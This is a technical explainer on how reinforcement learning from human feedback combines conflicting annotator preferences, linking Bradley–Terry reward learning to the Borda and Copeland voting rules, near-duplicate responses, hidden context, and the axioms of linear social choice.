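# Combining human preferences into a training target for AI: voting rules, extrapolated volition and whether the result can be audited

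## How human judgments become a training target

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, using an enormous body of human writing. This stage is called pretraining. A pretrained model tends to reproduce whatever its sources contain, including harmful and biased text, so developers train it further. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred.

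People prefer different responses. For example, one reader wants a blunt answer to a medical question, while another wants a gentle one. A developer who trains a single model for both has to combine their conflicting judgments into one training target, and the whole procedure for doing this is an aggregator. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group's conflicting preferences can yield one collective decision, has long dealt with such procedures, mostly for elections. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compare elections with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

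### From comparisons to a model

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its older model GPT-3, is an early and well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the model wrote between four and nine responses and an annotator ranked them, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a test interface. The annotators were about 40 contractors. OpenAI's researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

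The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model is a function $r$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score. To fit one, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ on prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into that probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps.

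Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y^+$ for the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ for the one they rejected. The sum runs over every comparison. A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the chosen response scores 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores 3 points below.

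The formula combines different people's judgments into one score by summing over them, with no symbol for the annotator. If two people disagree about the same pair, each adds a term to the sum. One term shrinks as the other grows, so the minimum lies at a compromise. For example, if 100 people compare a single pair and 73 prefer the same response, fitting that pair alone gives a gap of about 1 between the two responses' scores.

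Last comes the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, it goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$. Developers adjust the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

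$D$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term inside the brackets is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it. KL is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. A larger $\beta$ gives the score more weight relative to the penalty.

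There is a practical reason for the penalty. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can drift away from them, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. (They use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty itself, the inverse of the $\beta$ above.) If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would be

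$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big),$$

so each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Take two responses that start out equally likely, with a score gap of 0.1. With $\beta = 1$ the better-scoring response ends up with 52.5% of their joint probability. With $\beta = 50$ it gets 99.3%. A narrow preference among annotators can come out of training as a near-certainty in the model's behavior.

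The method spread because it worked. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express a response's score as $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two scores. Substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves only the policy to train, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method still relies on comparisons and the Bradley–Terry assumption, and it still combines conflicting judgments by summing their losses.

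Training on a constitution, a written list of principles, replaces some human comparisons with a model's. In the version that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) presented in *Constitutional AI*, a model first criticizes and revises its own responses using the principles, and trains on the revisions. A model then judges which of two responses better fits a principle, and those judgments replace human labels about harm. Humans still supplied the labels about helpfulness, and the rest of the training worked as in RLHF. The team used around ten principles, which they said they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They wanted, in part, to make the training goals easier to understand, because human labels often stay private and nobody can summarize what tens of thousands of them add up to. The AI company Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues did this work, still uses the approach. Anthropic (2026) describes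 the later training of its Claude models as aiming at behavior in line with "Claude's constitution". Somebody still has to choose the principles, so aggregation shifts from judgments about responses to judgments about principles. Some projects have asked members of the public which principles to include.

### Ballots, voting rules and majority contests

Each annotator's recorded judgments on a set of responses form a ballot, and social choice theorists call the full collection of ballots a preference profile. A voting rule takes the ballots and returns a winner, a ranking or a lottery over the options. An axiom is a property that one may require of a voting rule. Unanimity, among the mildest axioms, requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks the preferred option higher.

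Suppose that 100 annotators rank three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, as follows.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | B | C |
| 49 | B | C | A |

A majority contest compares two options, regardless of where voters rank the others. On these ballots, A beats B by 51 to 49, A beats C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 100 to 0. An option that wins all its majority contests is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Here, A is the Condorcet winner.

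There is a case for choosing either A or B as the winner, depending on whether one cares more about majorities or broad acceptability. A is the first choice of a bare majority and the last choice of everyone else. B is nobody's last choice, and it would become the majority's favorite if two annotators changed their minds. Standard reward learning, under idealized conditions, gives B a higher score than A. Unanimity rules out only placing C above B.

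A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Three established voting rules each choose a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, chooses C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, chooses B.

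### Noise or disagreement

The pipeline fits two quite different accounts of what annotators are doing when they choose.

In the noise reading, one response really is better, and annotators perceive this imperfectly. If two annotators disagree, one of them has made a mistake, and with enough comparisons the mistakes cancel out. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the implicit assumption of standard reward modeling, which treats annotators as interchangeable observers of a common truth. Training is then estimation, and the right questions about it are statistical ones, such as how many comparisons it needs and how large the error is.

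In the disagreement reading, annotators choose differently because they want different things. More data will not make someone who wants blunt answers agree with someone who wants gentle ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research on language data in which annotators' disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, personal interpretation or differing values, and is not necessarily error. If so, there is no single true score to estimate. Training then chooses among conflicting preferences, as an election does, even if no one intended it to, and the right questions are who votes and by what rule.

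On the ballots above, A beats B by 51 to 49. This split could be noise, in which case A and B are about equally good and it matters little which one the model produces, or it could be disagreement, in which case 51 people's favorite is 49 people's last choice. The record of that contest is the same in both cases, but the full set of ballots is evidence against noise. All 100 annotators put B above C, so if A and B were about equally good, nearly all of them should also put A above C, and 49 do not. No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the results of all three contests.

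A developer can notice this only by asking many people about the same responses. Ouyang and colleagues report that, because of cost, most of their comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. Where they measured agreement, contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Careless labeling by contractors who share one standard could produce that figure just as easily as careful labeling by contractors with different standards. The team leaned towards the second explanation, and wrote that nobody can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

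How to treat disagreement between annotators may depend on their role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case disagreement is noise and the designers may overrule anyone. They may supply evidence, either about a fact, where disagreement is again mostly error, or about what a community thinks, where the spread of opinion is what should be measured. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, a kind of "mini-legislature", and how to combine their votes becomes a question of fairness. High agreement is therefore a sign of quality if annotators are extending the designers' judgment or reporting facts, but not if they represent a divided public.

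OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, which makes sense if they are meant to extend the designers' judgment, and partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, which makes sense if their judgments are meant as evidence about a community. Because the selection mixed these two aims, it's hard to say how high the 73% agreement rate should have been.

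Some labels may reflect no real opinion, rather than a noisy estimate of the truth or a settled disagreement. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often give unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same happens in annotation, especially on questions of value. Using two public datasets, they show that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether content is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Many majority labels therefore depend on a decision about whose answers to count, though the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily the right ones, since the filter also changes who gets a vote. Ghafouri and colleagues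 also describe annotators who disagree because they interpret the question differently. For example, one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A better questionnaire might reduce this kind of disagreement, but changing the voting rule will not.

### Where the election comparison strains

Dai and Fleisig describe how RLHF differs from the elections that social choice theorists usually study. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but the possible responses to a prompt are effectively unlimited, and annotators see only the few that a model wrote. Dai and Fleisig count each prompt-response pair as a separate option, because the reward model has to score any response to any prompt. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) emphasizes that the list of options also changes during the voting, because the model changes as developers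 collect data. For example, some of the responses that InstructGPT's contractors ranked came from models trained using earlier rankings.

Preference data is also sparse. Voting theorists often assume that every voter ranks every candidate, but an annotator compares only a few of the vast number of possible responses, and annotators with different views may not see the same ones. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each judged by a single annotator.

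An election only has to choose a winner from the options on the ballot, but a reward model must also score options that nobody voted on. Halpern and colleagues say it has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and people who weren't asked. Ouyang and colleagues tested the last of these by splitting their contractors into five groups, training reward models on four groups and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% to 69.6%. This suggests that reward models can generalize to other contractors who passed the same screening test. It is much weaker evidence about the wider public, because most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

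Because of these differences, social choice theorems do not apply to RLHF unchanged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls the classical impossibility results "suggestive but not directly dispositive". But even a reward model that predicted every annotator's choices perfectly would still need some rule, as an election does, for choosing between A and B when annotators disagree. Dai and Fleisig distinguish this problem of combining conflicting judgments from the problem of generalizing from the judgments collected to new cases, and they found that RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on generalization.

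Elections usually allow a recount. The counterpart for an aggregator is an audit, in which someone outside the developer checks whether the stated ballots and voting rule produced the deployed model. An audit establishes whether the developer followed its announced procedure, not whether that procedure was fair. Current disclosures give an auditor little of the necessary information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for instance, lists broad sources of training data but does not describe annotators' comparisons or how the company combined them.

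## The voting rule hidden in reward learning

A developer who trains a reward model doesn't have to pick a voting rule, because the Bradley–Terry loss already contains one. With enough comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, minimizing the loss ranks the responses by Borda count, a rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in eighteenth-century France.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

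In an election, the Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. The total is therefore the number of pairwise comparisons the option wins across all voters, and dividing by the number of comparisons turns it into an average win rate. To carry this over to reward learning, fix a prompt and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Then

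$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

which is the chance that a random annotator prefers $y$ to a random competitor.

The theorem, in the form that Halpern and colleagues give it, concerns scores $r^*$ that minimize the loss and are finite. For any two responses,

$$r^*(y) > r^*(y') \iff \mathrm{Borda}(y) > \mathrm{Borda}(y').$$

The proof takes two steps. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is

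$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big].$$

At the minimum, a small change to the score of a single response cannot lower the loss, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. That derivative is $D(y)$ times the average, over competitors $z$, of $\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$. The first term is the win rate that the scores predict and the second is the win rate in the data. Setting the derivative to zero makes their averages equal:

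$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big)\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y).$$

For the second step, the left-hand side equals $f(r^*(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r^*(z))]$. The function $f$ is the same for every response, and it rises strictly with $t$ because $\sigma$ does. So one response has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score.

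The condition that the scores be finite matters in practice, because if one response won every comparison, raising its score would always lower the loss further and no minimum would exist. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this by adding a penalty on large scores, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, and shows that the ranking still follows the Borda count.

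Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets predicted win rates equal to actual ones to Ernst Zermelo, who was working out how to rate tournament players in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2009, in a comparison of Borda voting with Zermelo's method, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF. The theorem is useful here because, without the Bradley–Terry assumption, it covers annotators who want different things and whose choices no single set of scores could reproduce.

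### The 51-to-49 ballots

In the earlier example, 51 of the 100 annotators rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. A wins 51% of comparisons with B and 51% with C, so its average win rate is 0.51. B wins 49% against A and all of them against C, for an average of 0.745. C averages 0.245. The table gives the scores that minimize the loss, with A's score fixed at zero, and the resulting output of a model that started with the three responses equally likely. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores.

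| Response | Borda score | Fitted reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.745 | 0.71 | 58% | 97% |
| A | 0.51 | 0 | 29% | 3% |
| C | 0.245 | −0.80 | 13% | under 0.1% |

B ranks first, although a majority prefers A to B. The fitted scores mispredict every contest. They predict that B beats A 67% of the time, when the true figure is 49%, that A beats C 69% of the time instead of 51%, and that B beats C 82% of the time instead of always. Only each option's average win rate matches the data. For B, the predicted 67% and 82% average to 74.5%, as do the true 49% and 100%.

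With this pattern of ballots, B stays ahead until two-thirds of the annotators put A first, so the reversal doesn't require a close vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which argues for replacing Borda with a randomized rule, gives an example with five people and three colors. Three rank the colors blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so a model trained on these votes would lean towards red, though 60% of the group likes blue best.

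### One label per pair

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects do this and discard the size of the majority as noise. On the ballots above, this method leaves the labels A over B, A over C, and B over C.

The theorem still applies, with each $P(y \succ y')$ rounded to 0 or 1. A response's average win rate is now the fraction of majority contests it wins, and ranking responses by majority contests won is the Copeland rule. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. Since A wins all its comparisons, the loss alone has no finite minimum, and the penalty on large scores determines how far apart the scores are. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and one label per pair, the scores are about 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. At $\beta = 1$, the model produces A 83% of the time.

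A step that looks like data cleaning has changed the winner, although the people, their opinions and the loss function are the same as before. The step can be reasonable. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* because the Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first and the Borda count does not. But it also treats a 51-to-49 split exactly like a unanimous vote, which is why the last choice of 49 people ends up with 83% of the output. It also can't pick a winner when majority preferences form a cycle. In Conitzer and colleagues' 23-voter example, each of the three options wins one contest, so majority labels give them all the same score.

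*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* remarks that machine learning systems already aggregate preferences "often implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny", and majority labeling is a good example. A file of majority labels looks the same whether the votes were 51 to 49 or 100 to 0, so an auditor would need the individual votes to know what difference taking the majority made.

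### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses are in the sample. Suppose that 70 of the 100 annotators, instead of 51, rank A, B, C. A now leads with 0.70 to B's 0.65. Then the model that generates the responses produces a second wording of C. Every annotator prefers B to both versions of C, so B's average rises to 0.77 and B takes the lead, although no annotator has changed their mind.

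Language models make this likely because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, they tend to express a few substantive answers in many wordings, and the number of wordings in a dataset depends on how developers sampled and filtered the responses. Voting theorists have studied the same problem in elections since the 1980s. They call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate never changes the winner, and the Borda count fails this test.

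Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to responses that are similar without being identical. They represent each response as a point in space, for instance by the list of numbers that a language model uses to encode a text, so that similar responses lie close together. Let $\hat r$ be the scores learned from a set of responses $M$, and $\hat r'$ the scores learned after adding a new response $x'$. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every $M$ and every $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that whenever $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some response $x$ in $M$,

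$$|\hat r'(x) - \hat r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r(z) - \hat r'(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in M.$$

The first condition requires a response and its near-copy to get nearly the same score. The second requires that adding the copy barely changes any existing score. Both apply only when the recorded win rates match those of the whole population, so scores may still change if the new comparisons provide real information.

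Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning fails this definition, and they repair it by giving crowded responses less weight. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the whole response space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the sample. Their loss is

$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

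For example, three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share about 0.42. If annotators' preferences change smoothly across the space, the method that minimizes this loss is robust to approximate clones.

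The new ranking orders options by their weighted average win rate. In the example with 70 annotators, A leads again if A and B each get a third of the weight and the two versions of C share the remaining third. The weights don't change the result on the original 51-to-49 ballots, where B still wins. The repair removes the influence of duplicates but still favors compromise options, as the Borda count does.

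Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They had the model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard reward learning scored descriptions about romance highest on average, but after they added near-copies to the data, it scored descriptions about art highest. The weighted version's averages hardly moved. This confirms that the effect can occur with real text and neural networks. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish how often the effect occurs, since they built the dataset to contain distinct categories and used a language model in place of people.

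The repair also depends on a measure of distance, which somebody has to choose. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" may be close under such a measure, and the weighted loss would then treat them as near-copies. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying which responses count as close.

### Differences that the data leave out

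A reward model is trained on which response an annotator chose, but not on who chose it or why. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that influences the choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, instructions or passing mood, and information shown only to the annotator.

The main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously hurts the students who need the money.

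The reason lies in how the Borda count treats strength of preference. Let $u(y,z)$ be how much an annotator with hidden context $z$ values response $y$, and let $F_z$ convert that value into a percentile among all the responses, as judged by the same annotator. When responses are drawn uniformly, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z\big(u(y,z)\big)\big].$$

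Each annotator contributes a percentile, which doesn't record the size of the gain or loss. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and would each gain 10 units from seeing the grant information, while everyone else would lose 1 unit to annoyance. Including the information would produce an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but it would win only 20% of comparisons with leaving it out.

Better analysis of the comparisons cannot solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not be enough to determine which response has the higher average value, because populations with different strengths of feeling can make the same choices. Procaccia and colleagues show that with just two annotators and two responses, a method's estimate of the average rewards can be off by an arbitrarily large amount.

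Reward learning does rank responses by average value if hidden differences act like random noise that is independent for each response and equally spread for all of them. The noise reading of disagreement roughly fits this description. The college example does not, because opinions about the grant information vary far more than opinions about an ordinary answer. Ranking by average value is also risky, as Siththaranjan and colleagues mention, because it gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

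They first tested the theory on artificial data, where responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values a response at twice its number and the other half values it at zero. The average value therefore keeps rising past 0.8 while the Borda count falls by about half, and the learned scores followed the Borda count.

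The second experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, without including in the combined data which instruction applied. They then used the models to score responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for the combined model.

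Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range signals that something unrecorded is affecting people's choices. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. This drop revealed the conflict between the two sets of data without anyone having labeled it. Ranking responses by the low end of their range cut the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4% in the better of two versions, but accuracy at predicting which response people found more helpful fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

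These results are good evidence that pooling can hide a conflict and that a reward model can be built to detect it. They are weaker evidence about the Borda count, since any method that reduces two opposed goals to a single score has to compromise somewhere. The rates are also for reward models, not for chatbots trained on them. And ranking by the low end of the range is another way of combining judgments, which gives special weight to whichever standard scores a response lowest. That makes sense when one of the standards is about harm, but would make less sense if the disagreement were about humor.

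*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Shirali and colleagues that pooled training departs from the average of individuals' choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences vary. Other researchers record the missing context where they can. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a separate reward model for each group of similar annotators, and methods that estimate a few numbers for each user and adjust the scores accordingly. They also relay a warning that the second kind can reinforce what a user already believes.

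### Defenses of the standard method

One defense is that the Borda count is a good rule here. It favors responses that most people find acceptable, like B on the 51-to-49 ballots, over responses that some love and others hate. A company that gives the same model to millions of people has reason to want broadly acceptable answers. The Borda count also satisfies unanimity, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes, though that guarantee can fail when the reward model is not free to score each response separately. The usual objection, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that such a rule rewards blandness. How much this matters depends on the prompt, since people often want a compromise in advice about a family argument but seldom in a poem.

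Xiao and colleagues defend the method on different grounds. They ask why RLHF works so well if it violates basic majority principles, and answer that it respects them under realistic conditions. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of distinct responses to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and an annotator's choices may even form a cycle. They prove that, under this assumption, reward learning ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and reproduces the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. This is because, with one vote per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rules coincide.

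Other researchers sometimes shorten the result when they cite it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, mentions only that a single evaluator labels each comparison, but the full assumption also requires a label for every pair. That requirement matters because Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that reward learning can contradict the majority ranking when some pairs get more comparisons than others. Xiao and colleagues find that even under the full assumption, the method can violate unanimity among the recorded votes. If the only three labels put A over B, B over C and C over A, all three responses get equal scores, although every recorded vote between A and B favors A.

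Some real data do fit the assumption. InstructGPT's contractors each ranked a whole set of responses, which gives one label for every pair as long as nobody else ranked the same set. But the theorem then counts a single annotator's choice as the majority. Suppose that for each of the three pairs in the 51-to-49 example, a developer picks one of the 100 annotators at random. A wins both of its comparisons 26% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. The theorem holds in every case, but A, the option that a majority of the 100 prefers, comes first only about a quarter of the time. If a single random annotator judges all three pairs, A comes first 51% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority principles "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring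 more annotators.

The protection also disappears as soon as the reward model generalizes. Suppose a thousand prompts each offer a choice between a blunt answer, a gentle one and an evasive one, with one random annotator for each pair. Each pair of responses has only one label, but a reward model that has learned to recognize the three kinds of answer has a thousand labels for each pair of kinds, and those labels reproduce the split in the population. If opinion divides as in the 51-to-49 example, the model's scores follow the Borda count again and the majority's favorite loses. The theorem protects majorities only if the reward model treats every response as unrelated to the others, and such a model would be useless for scoring new responses. Halpern and colleagues hint at a more likely explanation for the success of RLHF when they say it has done well on tasks where annotators largely agree.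 On such tasks, the Borda and Copeland rules usually pick the same winner.

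## What is lost when the reward model generalizes

The proof that reward learning follows the Borda count assumes that each response can have any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters, which is how it can score responses that nobody has compared. Changing the parameters to correct one comparison therefore also shifts many others. As a result, the fitted scores can depart from the Borda count and even reverse a preference that every annotator shares, which the Borda count never does.

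### Rewards as weighted sums

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves this for a very simple kind of reward model, in a framework known as linear social choice. Each response $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, a list of $d$ numbers describing it, and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta_1\phi_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(y).$$

Halpern and colleagues explain that developers can build a linear reward model by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model and training a single layer of weights $\theta$ on the numbers that the rest of the network computes for each text. These numbers are the text's features. They stay fixed, and training chooses only $\theta$. The reward model scores a response by the weighted sum of its features. Annotators also rank responses by weighted sums, each using their own weights.

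Training minimizes

$$\sum_{y \neq y'} n(y \succ y')\;\ell\big(r_\theta(y') - r_\theta(y)\big),$$

where $n(y \succ y')$ is the number of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a given gap between the two scores. Setting $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^t)$ gives the Bradley–Terry loss.

The theorem applies if $\ell$ falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. (The graph of a convex function never bends downwards.) For any such loss, there are features and ballots for which every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks them the other way round. The Bradley–Terry loss and other common losses meet these conditions. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes a complete ranking from every annotator.

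The rule violates pairwise majority consistency on the same ballots. This axiom requires the rule to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and some choice of weights produces it.

### How training reverses a unanimous preference

Suppose the two features measure how detailed and how warm a response is, compared with a terse, cool response R. Two annotators each give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4. A third gives detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0. All three rank P, Q, R and a near-copy of each. The last column gives the rewards that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs.

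| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the two | Value to the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| P′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Q′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| R′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer R′ to R, but R has the higher reward. The fitted weights are about 0.42 for detail and 0.09 for warmth.

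The reason is easier to see if we first leave out the near-copies. Two annotators rank the responses P, Q, R from best to worst, and one ranks them in reverse. If each response could have any score, the loss would be smallest with P 0.47 above Q and Q 0.47 above R. A weighted sum of detail and warmth can produce these gaps. P has one more unit of detail than Q and the same warmth, so detail must have a weight of 0.47. Q has one more unit of both than R, but detail already accounts for the whole gap, so warmth must have a weight of zero. Two of the annotators care mostly about warmth, but we can't tell that from these rankings.

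R′ is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than R, so it scores 0.047 lower with those weights. Adding the copies and the three votes for R′ shifts the weights towards warmth, but only a little. R and R′ are so similar that a larger shift would barely change the gap between their scores, and so barely reduce that pair's loss, but it would make the fit noticeably worse for the 12 pairs of responses that lie far apart. R′ would score higher than R only if warmth had more than twice the weight of detail.

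The general proof works in the same way, moving the copies closer together until their effect on the weights is negligible. (The published version gives the majority equal weights on both features, which would make them prefer R to R′. A larger weight on the second feature, as here, corrects this.)

Some weighted sums do preserve everyone's shared preference. For example, the two annotators' weights both rank every pair as the majority does and put R′ above R. Minimizing the loss does not select them because the loss depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their order. The reversed gap is only 0.04, but policy training with a large $\beta$ would magnify it.

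*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that even a single annotator is enough if the weight vector must have a fixed length. The total weight is then limited, and comparisons between very different responses have the most influence on how training distributes it. Disagreement between annotators creates a similar limit even when none is imposed, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair incurs a heavy penalty from the comparisons that favored the other response.

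### A linear version of the Copeland rule

Training on majority labels amounts to the Copeland rule when scores are unconstrained. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this training restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards. But no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee that it will respect unanimous preferences. Sometimes no weighted sum can reproduce the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. Majority labels don't show which pairs were unanimous, so the rule may reverse one of those.

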